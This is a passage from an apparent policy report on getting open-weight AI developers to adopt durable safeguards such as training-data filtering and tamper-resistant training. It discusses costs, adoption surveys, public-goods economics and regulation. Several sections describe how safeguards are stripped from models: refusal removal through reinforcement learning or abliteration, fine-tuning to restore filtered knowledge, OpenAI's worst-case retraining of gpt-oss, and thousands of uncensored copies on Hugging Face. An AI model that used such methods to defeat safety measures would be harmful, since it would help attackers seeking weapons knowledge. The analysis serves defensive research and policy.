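Counting operations may understate the computing time that filtering takes, because a job can occupy a chip without using its full arithmetic speed. The team's filtering run took about a day and a half on 80 high-end Nvidia chips. If it occupied all of them throughout, it used 2,880 chip-hours, or 18% of the roughly 15,600 used to train one model. Better engineering could probably reduce that share a good deal, and it would be smaller still for a larger model.

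The amount of computing needed for tamper-resistant training is less predictable because it depends on how many attacks the developer simulates and how long each one lasts. The main drawback is the damage to the model. Companies are unlikely to release a chatbot that has lost more than half its score on a general test, however well it resists tampering.

### Harmless text and lost ability

Filters err mostly by removing harmless documents. O'Brien's team had a large language model check about 75,000 web documents that the word list had flagged, and it classified only about 11% as containing worrying material. The strict filter removed every flagged document, so most of what it removed was probably harmless.

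Many of the mistakes occurred because the Covid-19 pandemic put virology terms into writing on unrelated subjects. Even the milder filter, which used a classifier, removed a news story about oil prices during the Omicron wave and an encyclopedia article on a college basketball tournament that the pandemic had cut short. It also removed a programmer's question about protecting software from copying, for no obvious reason.

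These losses barely showed up in the ordinary tests. That is reassuring for a developer whose customers want help with emails and code, but the tests cover only a small part of what people do with a model. A hospital might notice that its model had become vague about hepatitis, because the filter removed papers on that disease. Glarou and Jaggi found the same pattern when they suppressed medical knowledge, with the most damage in medicine, less in biology and very little elsewhere. The same filter therefore removes more knowledge that customers need when a developer sells to laboratories than when it sells to law firms.

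More precise filters, such as ones that remove phrases instead of whole documents, would reduce this drawback, and O'Brien's team thought improving precision was a manageable engineering problem.

### The risk of having to start again

The risk that a faulty filter will force a developer to pretrain its model again can easily add more to the expected cost than the filtering itself. If filtering adds 1% to the cost of a training run and there is a 5% chance of having to repeat the run, the expected cost of the repeat is 5% of a run, five times the cost of the filtering. A delay of several months might hurt the developer more than the expense, since the leading open models now replace one another within months.

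A filter that works on small models could still fail on large ones, which may need more thorough filtering. A closed lab could therefore help adopters more by testing one filter on a very large model and publishing the results, including any failures, than by releasing another method that nobody has tested at that size.

### Expertise

Someone also has to decide what the filter should remove. O'Brien's team saved a lot of work by starting from papers that biologists had already sorted for WMDP. A developer that wanted to filter chemistry or hacking would need people who know which parts of those subjects are dangerous, and few small companies employ them.

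A published filter supplies only some of this knowledge. O'Brien's team released its code but redacted the parts of its prompts that list dangerous topics. That was a sensible precaution, but it means adopters have to write their own list. The team also trained its classifier only on English text, and suspected that this was why it wrongly removed some translation exercises. Moonshot, DeepSeek and Alibaba train on a lot of Chinese text, so they would need new examples and tests before they could rely on the classifier.

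After training, the developer needs people who can attack the model properly. *TamperBench* makes part of this easier with free software that runs many standard attacks from a single script. But even specialists can disagree about whether a test was hard enough, as they did over *Deep Ignorance*.

### Developers who start from someone else's model

Companies that pretrain their own models bear most of these costs. Many smaller developers instead download a base model, such as one of Alibaba's Qwen series, fine-tune it for a language or an industry, and release the result under a new name.

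Such a developer cannot filter the pretraining text because the model has already learned from it, and can rarely afford to pretrain a new model. Pretraining one of the *Deep Ignorance* models took 128 high-end chips for about five days, and O'Brien's team did all of the project's pretraining under a contract worth $476,000. The resulting models perform well below other free models of the same size. A company that fine-tunes models for law firms would have to spend far more to pretrain a base model its customers would accept.

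A developer that fine-tunes someone else's base model can leave dangerous documents out of its own fine-tuning data, but that does not remove dangerous knowledge already in the base model. Unlearning and tamper-resistant training can be applied to finished models, but they have done badly in independent tests. The most effective option is to start from a base model whose training data somebody else has already filtered, if a good one exists.

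The original maker's decision whether to filter therefore carries over to everything others build on its model. The *Deep Ignorance* results suggest that ordinary fine-tuning would not give a filtered model the dangerous knowledge that filtering kept out, so downstream developers would inherit the protection without doing anything or knowing about it. If the maker does not filter, they all inherit the dangerous knowledge. A closed lab that publishes a filter needs to persuade the companies that pretrain base models to use it, and there are far fewer of these companies than developers who build on their models.

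## What open-weight developers have adopted so far

Few companies pretrain popular base models, and Casper and colleagues checked what the developers of ten widely used 2025 models had reported. Six of the developers reported selecting their training data partly for safety. Only OpenAI reported testing what its model could do after hostile retraining, and none mentioned training a model to resist tampering. This is a poor record, but most of these models came out before anyone had published strong evidence that filtering training data works.

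### Ten popular models of 2025

Casper and colleagues used Hugging Face download figures as of 15 October 2025 to identify the ten most downloaded organisations that had released a general-purpose text model that year, and picked the most downloaded model from each. They searched the technical reports and model cards (developers' short public descriptions of their models) for safeguards that matter especially for open weights. They recorded how much each developer had written about these safeguards but did not judge their quality.

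| Developer | Model | Selecting training data for safety | Testing after hostile retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | Qwen3 | One to three sentences | No mention |
| DeepSeek | DeepSeek-R1 | No mention | No mention |
| Z.ai | GLM-4.5 | No mention | No mention |
| Google | Gemma 3 | One to three sentences | No mention |
| Nvidia | Nemotron Nano | A paragraph | No mention |
| IBM | Granite 3.3 | A dedicated section | No mention |
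| Microsoft | Phi-4 | A paragraph | No mention |
| OpenAI | gpt-oss | A paragraph | A separate paper |
| LG AI Research | EXAONE Deep | No mention | No mention |
| GSAI-ML | LLaDA-8B | No mention | No mention |

No developer mentioned tamper-resistant training. Nor did any mention releasing a model in stages or marking it so that investigators could trace copies.

The six developers who described selecting data did not necessarily filter dangerous knowledge out of pretraining. Casper and colleagues note that some of the paragraph-length descriptions concern safety training after pretraining, which leaves in place what the model has already learned. A developer can also select data for safety by blocking pornographic or abusive websites, which would not stop a model from learning virology.

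However, Casper and colleagues warn that "no mention" does not mean a developer did nothing, and they did not intend the table as a scorecard. They also looked at image and video generators that people often use to make deepfakes. Among those, only the developers of FLUX and Alibaba's Wan mentioned selecting training data for safety.

Choosing models by downloads also favors small models that run on cheap hardware, but someone planning an attack would probably want the most capable model available. Moonshot, Mistral, Meta and Amazon are not among the ten.

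### OpenAI's tests of gpt-oss

Before releasing gpt-oss-120b in August 2025, OpenAI tried to build the most dangerous version of it that an outsider could make. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes the attempt. It assumes an attacker with technical expertise and a computing budget of at least a million dollars, who could retrain gpt-oss but not build a similar model from scratch.

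They removed refusals with reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever behavior earns a reward. They rewarded answers that complied with unsafe requests. Refusals fell to almost zero, and the model kept its general abilities.

Then they trained gpt-oss to be better at dangerous work. For biology, they rewarded it for answering questions with the help of a web browser. It was weakest at finding faults in laboratory protocols, so they had o3, another OpenAI model, insert mistakes into real protocols and trained gpt-oss to spot them. For hacking, they trained it on 264 "capture the flag" challenges, puzzles in which a player must break into a deliberately vulnerable program.

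The main comparison was with OpenAI's closed model o3. The retrained gpt-oss beat o3 by one point on one of four biology tests and did worse on the other three. On another set of tests, from SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies biological risks, it did about as well as o3 on average, and 3 to 5 points better than DeepSeek-R1 with a browser.

The hacking training hardly helped. The retrained model still performed worse than o3, and neither model could complete any of the simulated network break-ins without hints. Most of the gains in biology had come from removing refusals and improving the model's browsing. In hacking, the original model had never refused the test tasks, and the retrained one did not try to browse in 74% of attempts.

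OpenAI had judged o3 to be below its "High" level of risk. In biology, a model reaches that level if it can give a novice meaningful help in creating a known biological threat. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that the company's Safety Advisory Group reviewed the tests and concluded that gpt-oss-120b had not reached the High level in biology or hacking, even after this retraining. Wallace and colleagues also compared the model with open models from DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, and concluded that releasing gpt-oss would add little, if anything, to the biological abilities of open models.

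OpenAI's researchers did not retrain the rival open models, so those models' worst-case abilities may be higher than the study shows. This probably made gpt-oss look further ahead of its rivals than it was, an error that would make a company more cautious about releasing it. The researchers' training sets were also fairly small, which could have made the study understate the risk, because a patient attacker with better data might get more out of the model.

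### A filter with little visible effect

OpenAI also filtered the data for gpt-oss. It reused the filter for weapons-related text that it had built for GPT-4o, a closed model, and cut several biology datasets roughly in half.

Wallace and colleagues tested the effect of the cut by comparing gpt-oss with o4-mini, a closed model of similar general ability whose biology data OpenAI had not reduced in this way. Like gpt-oss, o4-mini was trained not to refuse, so that refusals would not affect the comparison. Gpt-oss did about as well in biology as its general ability would predict, which suggests that the cut made little difference. They add that an attacker might therefore gain little by quickly training the model on more biology. This is only somewhat reassuring, because the main reason is that the model seems to have lost little biology knowledge from the cut.

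Halving the biology datasets was a much milder treatment than the filtering in *Deep Ignorance*, which removed nearly everything it flagged. A model trained on half the documents on a subject may still learn most of the subject, because the documents overlap. The comparison also tested only the halving. OpenAI may have used the GPT-4o filter on both models, in which case the comparison could not have detected the filter's effect.

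The researchers also did not try giving the filtered documents back to gpt-oss, which an attacker with the right papers might do. They list this omission among the ways they may have underestimated the danger. The most thorough published test of a major open release therefore left out the attack that matters most for judging whether a filter is durable.

Still, OpenAI built a filter for a closed model and then used it on an open one, which is a small example of what the funding proposal is supposed to bring about. OpenAI had already paid for the filter and had staff who understood it. An outside developer would have neither advantage unless OpenAI published the filter with good instructions.

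Most of OpenAI's business is in closed models, so it is not a typical open-weight developer. It had its own advanced training software, a version of o3 without refusals to compare against, and a written policy that set a danger threshold before release. It could also have shelved gpt-oss without losing its main source of income. This makes it weak evidence that a company that depends on open models for its income would do the same.

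### Thinking Machines and Inkling

The best-documented case of 2026 is Thinking Machines Lab, which publishes its main models. In July it released Inkling, a model with 975 billion parameters. The company tested Inkling internally for dangerous knowledge, general misuse and harmful use of images and audio, and gave four outside organisations early access. FAR.AI tested for dangerous capabilities in hacking and in chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, Apollo Research for scheming and sabotage, Scale AI for general misuse, and Handshake AI for harm to vulnerable users.

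The *Inkling Model Card* (2026) reports that Thinking Machines Lab ran a fine-tuning study to find the model's worst-case abilities. The tests included versions with refusals suppressed, to estimate what the model could do without safeguards. The company concluded that releasing Inkling was unlikely to add material risk beyond that of existing open models.

According to the card, processing of the training data "may include" filtering to remove junk "or to advance safety or other objectives". This does not show whether the company removed anything about weapons. Thinking Machines Lab's *Inkling-Small Model Card* (2026), for a smaller model released two weeks later, has the same wording. Neither card describes any training meant to resist tampering.

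In November, Thinking Machines Lab released its next model in stages, which none of the ten developers in the 2025 survey had described doing. According to *Introducing Inkling 2 Small* (2026), customers could at first use the model only through the company's own service. The company planned to publish the weights the following week, after outside safety testing. A week is long enough to cancel the release if the testers find something alarming, but it gives hospitals and software makers almost no time to prepare.

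OpenAI and Thinking Machines each asked whether their model would add much to the danger from models that people could already download. By that standard, a developer whose model is no better than other open models can usually justify releasing it without durable safeguards, while the developer of the strongest open model faces more pressure. Even then, small increases in risk can add up. If five releases in a row each raise the best open score on a weapons test by three points, each may look harmless compared with the one before, but together they raise it by 15. Wallace and colleagues warn of this and recommend that developers also consider absolute risk.

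### The other developers in 2026

The survey ends in October 2025, and several of the developers it covers have since replaced their models more than once, so it does not show what Alibaba, DeepSeek and Z.ai do now. It did not cover Moonshot, Mistral, Amazon or Meta, so it also does not show whether those companies filtered the training data for Kimi K3.1 Pro, Mistral Large 4, Ergo or Muse Spark Open, or tested those models under hostile retraining. Meta gave Muse Spark Open extra safety training, but that training may not survive fine-tuning.

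There is more evidence on refusals. Thinking Machines published scores for several rivals on two safety tests to compare them with its own models. StrongREJECT consists of plainly harmful requests. FORTRESS has harmful requests worded to get past a model's refusals, along with similar-looking harmless ones. Higher scores are better in every column, and a low score in the last column means the model refuses too many harmless requests.

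| Developer | Model | StrongREJECT | FORTRESS, harmful | FORTRESS, harmless |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | Qwen3.5 | 99.4% | 77.3% | 95.4% |
| DeepSeek | V4 Pro | 98.6% | 36.0% | 98.5% |
| Moonshot | Kimi K2.6 | 99.8% | 65.6% | 97.2% |
| Z.ai | GLM-5.2 | 98.5% | 71.3% | 90.0% |
| Nvidia | Nemotron 3 Ultra | 98.7% | 77.6% | 90.5% |
| Thinking Machines | Inkling | 98.6% | 78.0% | 95.9% |
| OpenAI (closed) | GPT-5.6 Sol | 98.5% | 82.4% | 98.1% |
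| Anthropic (closed) | Claude Fable 5 | 98.7% | 96.0% | 55.1% |

All the open-weight developers in the table have trained their models to refuse plainly harmful requests, and the models do so about as reliably as those from closed labs. The models differ much more when the wording is devious, and DeepSeek's did worst. So these companies adopt safety methods, at least when anyone who types a harmful request can see the result.

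But the scores describe the models only as their developers released them. In *Is Abliteration Getting Harder?*, Young (2026) found that newer open models are not uniformly harder to strip of refusals than the ones they replaced.

### The safeguard that spread

Some open-weight developers have developed another kind of safeguard, the companion filter, which is a separate model that screens the main model's inputs and outputs much as Anthropic's classifiers do. Alibaba publishes Qwen3Guard, IBM publishes Granite Guardian and Nvidia publishes NemoGuard. Thinking Machines recommends adding such a filter to Inkling and says Llama Guard is compatible.

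A companion filter is convenient for the developer because it leaves the main model unchanged, so it cannot lower the model's test scores or spoil an expensive training run. The developer can also update it at any time. Filters suit customers who run public-facing services, too. A bank that offers a chatbot wants protection against embarrassing answers and malicious users, and it can choose a strict filter for one product and a looser one for another.

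Casper and colleagues call companion filters a meaningful contribution to open-weight safety, but they excluded them from the survey partly because users can easily disable them. Filters can protect a business such as a bank, which wants to keep them on, but they don't stop someone planning an attack, who will not install them.

These filters probably spread partly because they are easy to switch off. When Stability AI removed sexual images from its training data, users protested because the change affected everyone who used the new model. Users who dislike a companion filter can ignore it, so the developer loses almost none of them. Even a little pressure, or a little demand from business customers, is then enough to make the filter worthwhile.

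The success of companion filters is therefore good evidence that open-weight developers will build and give away safety tools their customers want. It is much weaker evidence that they would adopt a method that restricts every user. Publishing a pretraining filter as equally convenient software would save developers work, but their models would still lack some knowledge, and customers could not switch that restriction off.

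### Why the durable methods are missing

Casper and colleagues suggest three possible reasons for the gap in the 2025 reports. Developers may not be using the techniques, they may be using them without reporting it, or effective techniques may not exist yet. If developers are not using techniques that work, the most likely cause is weak incentives. The best explanation depends on the safeguard.

The lack of a good method is enough to explain why open-weight developers have not adopted tamper-resistant training. Even a developer that cared a great deal about misuse had reason to wait. It could have tried TAR in 2025, but that would have damaged its model and provided little protection. In a November update to the *International AI Safety Report*, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2025) called technical safeguards for open-weight models "immature" and noted that fine-tuning on fewer than 100 examples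 can undo unlearning meant to make a model resist harmful changes.

Open-weight developers are probably not using tamper-resistant training in secret. A company that had made its model hard to retrain would want to advertise it, and customers who tried to fine-tune the model would probably notice, as would outside researchers. *TamperBench* found that tampering defeated the safeguards of all 21 open models it tested.

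Developers do, however, already have working methods for testing models under hostile retraining, so a lack of methods cannot explain why nine of the ten developers reported no such test. Matching OpenAI's effort would be expensive, but a company that can pretrain a large model can easily afford a basic fine-tuning attack.

Weak incentives are a better explanation. A developer that runs the test will usually find that its safeguards can be removed, and publishing that result invites public criticism. If it never runs the test, few customers will ask why. Some developers may have run tests and not published bad results. OpenAI and Thinking Machines both published their results with a conclusion that supported releasing the model, so the published studies may be more favorable than what such tests typically find.

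The survey cannot show how developers respond to a published data filter that works, because the models came out too early. DeepSeek-R1, Gemma 3 and Qwen3 were all released in the first half of 2025, and *Deep Ignorance* appeared that August. Filtering has to be done before pretraining, so even developers that released models that autumn could hardly have used the paper's method. Filtering had been studied before, but *Deep Ignorance* was the first to show publicly that it could withstand so much retraining.

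Poor reporting is also a serious possibility. Chinese companies reportedly remove politically sensitive material from their training text, yet neither DeepSeek nor Z.ai mentioned selecting data for safety in the reports that Casper and colleagues read. They may not consider political filtering a safety measure, or they may prefer not to discuss it, so their silence is weak evidence about what they remove. The line in Inkling's model card shows that Western developers can be nearly as uninformative.

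As filtering methods improve, whether developers adopt them will depend more on incentives. Thinking Machines Lab has shown that a company built on open models can have reasons to study their safety. Its *Announcing Safety Research Grants* (August 2026) offered researchers up to $50,000 each in credits on the company's fine-tuning service for safety work on open-weight models. The credits would pay for many experiments on finished models, but not for pretraining new models on filtered text at the scale of *Deep Ignorance*.

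A closed lab would need to adjust the survey's figures before using them to estimate how many developers would adopt its method. Six in ten is too high for the filtering of dangerous knowledge, because some of the six were describing other kinds of data selection. Zero is a fair figure for tamper-resistant training in 2025, but a poor forecast of how many developers would adopt a method that worked without damaging their models.

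The models released in 2026 are a better test of whether developers have adopted data filtering, and outsiders can check without waiting for developers to report it. They can suppress a model's refusals and compare its scores in virology with its scores in other sciences, much as OpenAI did with gpt-oss and o4-mini. If a model scores well in chemistry and physics but unusually poorly in virology, its developer probably filtered the training data. If the strongest open models of 2026 score as well in virology as in other sciences, their developers either did not filter or filtered too lightly to matter.

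## How much protection partial adoption gives

Probably only some developers of strong open models will adopt a published method, even a good one. How much partial adoption helps depends on who is using the models. Someone who runs a model as released is safer if its developer has adopted the method. But a determined attacker can choose a different model, and a single capable one trained without the method may be all they need.

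### Sums, weakest links and best shots

In 1983 the economist Jack Hirshleifer pointed out that people's contributions to a public good can combine in different ways. If member $i$ contributes $x_i$, the amount $X$ that everyone enjoys might be

$$X = \sum_i x_i, \qquad X = \min_i x_i \qquad \text{or} \qquad X = \max_i x_i$$

Varian's *System Reliability and Free Riding* illustrates these rules with a city's defences. If all the builders' work strengthens the wall, protection depends on their total effort. If the wall varies in height and the enemy climbs it at the lowest point, protection depends on the weakest effort. If the city has several walls and only the highest one matters, protection depends on the best effort.

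Research on a safety method follows the best-shot rule, meaning that everyone's benefit depends on the best single effort. The protection of ordinary users is closer to a sum, because each developer that adopts the method adds to it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that many users have neither the skill nor the incentive to remove safeguards. Others weaken a model by accident when they adapt it to their own work, and the filtering in *Deep Ignorance* survived that kind of fine-tuning. The benefit to both groups is proportional to protected models' share of use, so adoption by one popular developer can matter more than adoption by several obscure ones.

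A determined attacker will tend to choose the open model that gives the most help after retraining, which depends on both the model's capability and its safeguards. Suppose, on an invented scale, that three open models, once retrained, would give an attacker 70, 64 and 50 points of help, and that a durable safeguard would cut any of them to 30. If only the 64-point model has the safeguard, the attacker still gets 70. If only the 70-point model has it, the attacker gets 64. If both have it, the attacker gets 50. A developer that adopts the safeguard alone therefore reduces the danger only if its model is the most dangerous, and only to the level of the second most dangerous.

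### The single holdout

In Varian's weakest-link model, the participant with the lowest ratio of benefit to cost determines how well everyone is protected. The others gain nothing by putting in more effort than that participant. If participants' costs differ, a larger group is less reliable because it is more likely to include someone with high costs. If each developer independently has a 90% chance of adopting a safeguard, the chance that all of them do is 81% with two developers, 59% with five and 35% with ten.

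Harrison and Hirshleifer (1989) tested all three rules with volunteers in *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods*. The results offer some encouragement. As theory predicted, free riding was highest under the best-shot rule and lowest under the weakest-link rule. Under the weakest-link rule, people know that nobody else's work can make up for their own shortfall, and that the shortfall endangers them too.

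An open-weight developer has less reason to adopt the safeguard, because most of the harm from an unprotected model would fall on other people, and the developer might win customers who dislike restrictions by leaving it out. A company that sells models on the promise that they never refuse has almost no reason to adopt it, so under Varian's rule the level of protection would be close to zero.

Varian also considers participants who act in turn and can see what the others have done. They settle on the highest level of effort that the least motivated participant will accept, instead of all doing little because each expects little from the rest. Open-weight developers release their models in turn, but many publish so little about their training data that rivals can't tell whether they filtered it. If they made their filtering easy to check, careful developers could rely on one another, though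 that wouldn't persuade a developer that doesn't want the safeguard.

Old models can also leave a gap in protection, because nobody can recall weights that people have downloaded. Even if every developer adopted a perfect method tomorrow, attackers could still use whatever dangerous abilities existing models have. The method would only stop them from gaining more.

### The $20 million example with a holdout

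In the invented example, a $20 million project would avert $200 million of harm if it succeeded and every open-weight developer used the result. Suppose it has a 70% chance of success and ten developers make equally capable models. Suppose also that determined attackers would cause $160 million of the harm, and ordinary use and accidents would cause the other $40 million. The table gives the expected harm averted, in millions of dollars.

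| Developers that adopt | If all protection adds up | If the weakest link decides everything | With the $160 million and $40 million split |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 70 | 0 | 14 |
| 8 | 112 | 0 | 22.4 |
| 9 | 126 | 0 | 25.2 |
| 10 | 140 | 140 | 140 |

With the split, society only just recovers the $20 million once eight developers adopt. The four closed labs together bear 20% of the harm, so they recover their money only if the project averts at least $100 million in harm. With the split, that requires all ten developers to adopt, though eight would be enough if all protection added up.

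Each of the first nine adopters averts $2.8 million of expected harm, and the tenth averts $114.8 million. The last developer to decide therefore has a lot of bargaining power if it knows it is last.

Partial adoption gives much more protection if the holdout's model is weaker than the others. If attackers using it could do only half as much damage, nine adopters would avert $81.2 million. That is a good return for society, but the labs' share, about $16 million, would still not cover their costs.

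### Copies with the safeguards already removed

*Open-weight AI models are unmonitorable, unguardrailed, and getting very good* points out that people can download a model that someone else has already stripped of its safety training, so an attacker may not have to alter one themselves.

Thousands of these versions are on Hugging Face. Casper (2025), in *Powerful Open-Weight AI Models*, found some 7,000 by searching the site for "uncensored" and "abliterated". (Abliteration edits a model's weights so that it stops refusing.) 何 (2026), in *Hugging Face遭揭露藏網絡攻擊AI模型 開源安全風險浮現*, cites a November 2026 report by the publication Transformer that the site had more than 6,500 in July. Other counts appear in Michigan Public's *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* (2026), 10a Labs' *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026), and *Consiglieres in the Shadow* (2025), a study of the models'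 use in cybercrime.

| Source | Period | What it counted | Number |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Consiglieres in the Shadow* | To 2025 | Uncensored models among more than 700,000 | 11,598 |
| Casper | November 2025 | Search results for two common labels | About 7,000 |
| 10a Labs | January 2024 to March 2026 | Original stripped models | 3,471 |
| 10a Labs | January 2024 to March 2026 | Originals, copies, merged models and datasets | 12,360 |
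| Michigan Public | May 2026 | Models listed as abliterated | Over 6,000 |
| Transformer, as reported by 何 | July 2026 | Models carrying any of three labels | Over 6,500 |

Together, these numbers don't show a trend, because each group used its own definition. The count in *Consiglieres in the Shadow* includes Mistral-7B-v0.1, a base model with 20 million downloads that Mistral itself released. Counts that use one definition throughout show fast growth. Hugging Face listed about 600 abliterated models in 2024 and ten times as many in May 2026. 10a Labs found that people produced about 89 original stripped models a month until late 2025, when a new tool automated most of the work, and about 338 a month afterwards.

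Taking these models down has a limited effect. Other users repackage each original 2.4 times on average, usually compressing it to run on ordinary computers, and those copies stay up when the original is removed. In October 2026 Hugging Face removed a version of GLM-5.3 that its uploader had advertised for offensive hacking, but 何 reports that the same uploader's other unrestricted models were still on the site.

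These counts all concern the removal of refusals, which does not give a filtered model the knowledge it never learned, so they aren't evidence that anyone has defeated a filter. But they show how widely one person's work can spread. If one enthusiast paid to teach virology to a filtered model and uploaded the result, every later attacker could get it for free, and the model's developer would in effect become a holdout.

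Some evidence also suggests that many people who want an unrestricted model do not look for the best one. 10a Labs examined 1,643 applications built on stripped models and classed a quarter of the applications as explicitly malicious. One family of models powered 30% of all the applications, mainly because a popular download service lets programmers install it with a single command. Durable safeguards on the most convenient models might therefore hinder some casual misuse even if a less convenient model lacked them, but they would do little to stop someone prepared to search for a week.

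### A barrier that gets cheaper every year

*Tamper resistance is a moving target we might not hit*, the Effective Altruism Forum post on biological weapons, examines how long a safeguard can last as computing gets cheaper. It estimates that undoing the filtering in *Deep Ignorance* cost around $200 for a model with about 7 billion parameters.

The post combines two rates to calculate how fast the cost of training falls. Each year, a dollar of computer hardware provides about 1.4 times as much computation as the year before. By Epoch AI's estimate, better training methods cut the computation needed to reach a given level of performance about threefold a year. Together, these cut the cost of reaching that level by a factor of about 4.2 (1.4 × 3) each year.

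Suppose a safeguard should still cost an attacker $10,000 to undo three years after release. If costs fall by a factor of $r$ each year, the cost on the day of release has to be

$$C_{\text{release}} = \$10{,}000 \times r^3$$

Hardware progress alone gives a factor of $1.4^3 = 2.74$, so the barrier has to start near $27,000. Both kinds of progress together give a factor of $4.2^3 = 74.1$, so it has to start near $740,000. The best filtering tested at this size falls short of these amounts by factors of about 140 and 3,700.

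Larger models cost more to retrain. If the cost grows in proportion to the number of parameters, a model with 700 billion parameters, slightly smaller than Meta's Muse Spark Open, costs 100 times as much to retrain as one with 7 billion.

| | Costs fall 1.4-fold a year | Costs fall 4.2-fold a year |
|---|---|---|
| Cost at release needed to keep $10,000 after three years | About $27,000 | About $740,000 |
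| Estimated cost for a 700-billion-parameter model at release | $20,000 | $20,000 |
| The same model after three years | About $7,300 | About $270 |

These estimates are rough. The $200 may be too high. Maiwald and colleagues used the chip time that O'Brien's team reported to estimate that one full attack costs about $50, which would divide every estimate for the large model by four. But both figures cover only computing. They assume that the attacker already has suitable text and knows how to fine-tune a model, though AI agents that can do the engineering are making fine-tuning easier. They also assume that a model that regains its test score regains its ability to do harm.

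The 4.2-fold rate is probably too fast for this purpose. Epoch AI's estimate is for training new models to a given level, and many of the improvements behind it come from better designs and better pretraining data. Someone retraining a three-year-old model has to keep its original design, so they may benefit from only some of these improvements. But a newer model may be cheaper to retrain, and if its developer hasn't used the safeguard, the attacker doesn't need the old one.

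The cost of training a similar model from scratch also limits how much protection a safeguard can give, because nobody will spend more than that to undo it. The post puts the original cost of Evo 2, an open model trained on DNA sequences, at about $10 million. The cost of training such a model would take over 13 years to fall to $100,000 at the slower rate, and a little over three years at the faster rate.

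### Does the cost grow with the model?

The post's author knew of no measurements of how tamper resistance changes with model size, and suggested a formula for comparing possibilities:

$$C = C_0 \left(\frac{N}{N_0}\right)^k$$

Here $C_0$ is the known cost at size $N_0$, and $k$ measures how fast the cost rises with size. If $k$ is 1, a model ten times the size costs ten times as much to restore. If restoring a 7-billion-parameter model costs $200, a 700-billion-parameter model would meet the three-year target if $k$ were about 1.07 at the slower rate of decline, or 1.78 at the faster one.

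Two experiments from late 2026 allow a rough comparison. When Glarou and Jaggi trained language models with filtering alone, the text needed to catch up with an unfiltered model fell from 130,000 tokens at 113 million parameters to 100,000 at about 1 billion. Each token takes more compute to process in a larger model, so the total compute needed rose about sevenfold while the size rose ninefold, which gives a $k$ of about 0.9. When they added their suppression steps, the compute needed rose almost 50-fold over the same range, which gives a $k$ of about 1.8.

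Maiwald and colleagues found an intermediate result for filtered protein models. Restoring the largest, with 3 billion parameters, took between 32 and 83 times as much computation as restoring one with 150 million, so $k$ was roughly 1.2 to 1.5. They had expected larger models to recover from less data because larger models learn faster. But filtering had also put the larger models further behind their unfiltered counterparts, which outweighed their faster learning. Restoring the largest model still cost less than $80.

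A $k$ of 1.8 would meet the harder target, but only if it held for models hundreds of times larger than any in the experiment. Glarou and Jaggi also used weaker suppression in their largest model than in the others, which makes the trend harder to interpret. With filtering alone, $k$ was slightly too low to meet even the easier target in the language models, but high enough in the protein models. Measurements on models with 10 billion and 100 billion parameters would be much more informative, and closed labs could afford to make them.

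### What a delay is worth

A safeguard that fails after a year can still be useful, but only if people use the year to build defences. The post treats safeguards as a way to gain time, and GovAI's *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape* describes data filtering in biological models as slowing or deterring attackers without stopping them. A few months may be enough to fix a widely used program, but vaccines and better screening of DNA orders take longer. A single developer that releases a capable model without safeguards can end the delay early.

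Price is also a limited deterrent in biology. A group that can pay for a laboratory and turn a pathogen into a weapon is unlikely to give up over a $10,000 computing bill. The barrier would mostly stop people with little money, who are also the least likely to manage the laboratory work. It might still matter if capable models make that work easier, or if the necessary text is much harder to get than the computing time.

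Partial adoption protects most when the developer of the strongest open model takes part. By Raschka's figures, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro was about three months behind closed models in early December 2026, and Amazon's Ergo was about six months behind. If Moonshot alone had used a durable safeguard, and Ergo had been the next-best open model, the safeguard would have set attackers back by about three months of progress. Another strong open model between the two would shorten the delay. For the protection to last, each new leader would also have to use the safeguard. Developers would have to decide on data filtering before pretraining, when they may not know that their model will be the leader.

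At first, only a few developers may need persuading. If only two companies have open models capable enough to help seriously with a pathogen, what other developers do hardly matters for that danger, and getting two companies to agree is much easier than getting ten. This advantage would shrink as training became cheaper and more developers reached the same level. A closed lab that wants its method to prevent a particular danger therefore has the best chance of full adoption just before the first open model becomes capable enough to pose that danger.

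Another reply is that a release should be judged only by the risk it adds, the standard OpenAI and Thinking Machines applied to their own releases. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) notes that fine-tuning can also remove the safeguards of closed models if their owners sell it, and cites a 2024 experiment that did this to OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo. However, OpenAI can inspect the training examples customers upload and close an account, so a fault in a closed service need not be permanent.

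The standard is sound for a model no more dangerous than existing unprotected ones, because safeguards on such a model do almost nothing to stop a determined attacker. But it doesn't excuse a developer from protecting the first open model with a new dangerous ability, since nearly all of that model's risk is added risk.

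## Rules, buyers and hosts that could make adoption worthwhile

Publishing a method makes adoption cheaper, but most open-weight developers would still lose customers by adopting it and gain little. Most would therefore need outside pressure to adopt it, which could come from a law, a large customer or a website that hosts models. The rules in force or under discussion in late 2026 mostly require documents from developers or depend on which country a model comes from. A developer can satisfy both kinds of rule with a model whose safeguards can be removed in an afternoon.

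### What a test would have to measure

Several proposals rely on testing models before release. Whether this testing rewards durable safeguards depends on whether and how testers modify the weights before asking dangerous questions. Suppose two equally capable models both refuse to help with weapons, but only the second model's developer kept weapons-related text out of the training data.

| What the testers do first | Model that only refuses | Model that refuses and never saw the text |
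|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Passes | Passes |
| Remove the refusals | Fails | Should pass |
| Remove the refusals and fine-tune on dangerous text | Fails | Depends on how much text and computing the testers use |

A regulator that used the first test would give developers no reason to filter training data, since refusal training is cheaper and gets the same result. Removing the refusals costs testers very little and is enough to distinguish a filtered model from one trained to refuse. The third test is the most realistic, but the regulator would have to decide how determined an attacker to imitate. *Deep Ignorance* and OpenAI, for example, imitated attackers with very different budgets.

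### The European Union's exemption for open models

The EU's AI Act applies to any company that puts a general-purpose model on the European market, wherever it is based. Qiu, Laufer and colleagues (2025) note in *A Formal Model of the Economic Impacts of AI Openness Regulation* that the Act exempts open-source models from disclosure and documentation requirements unless the developer makes money from the model. Meta's Muse Spark Open, whose licence limits commercial use, might therefore not qualify for the exemption.

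The exemption also doesn't cover models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes when training took more than $10^{25}$ operations. Developers of these models must test them, including with simulated attacks, and reduce the risks they find, even if the weights are public. The strongest open models of 2026 probably exceed that threshold.

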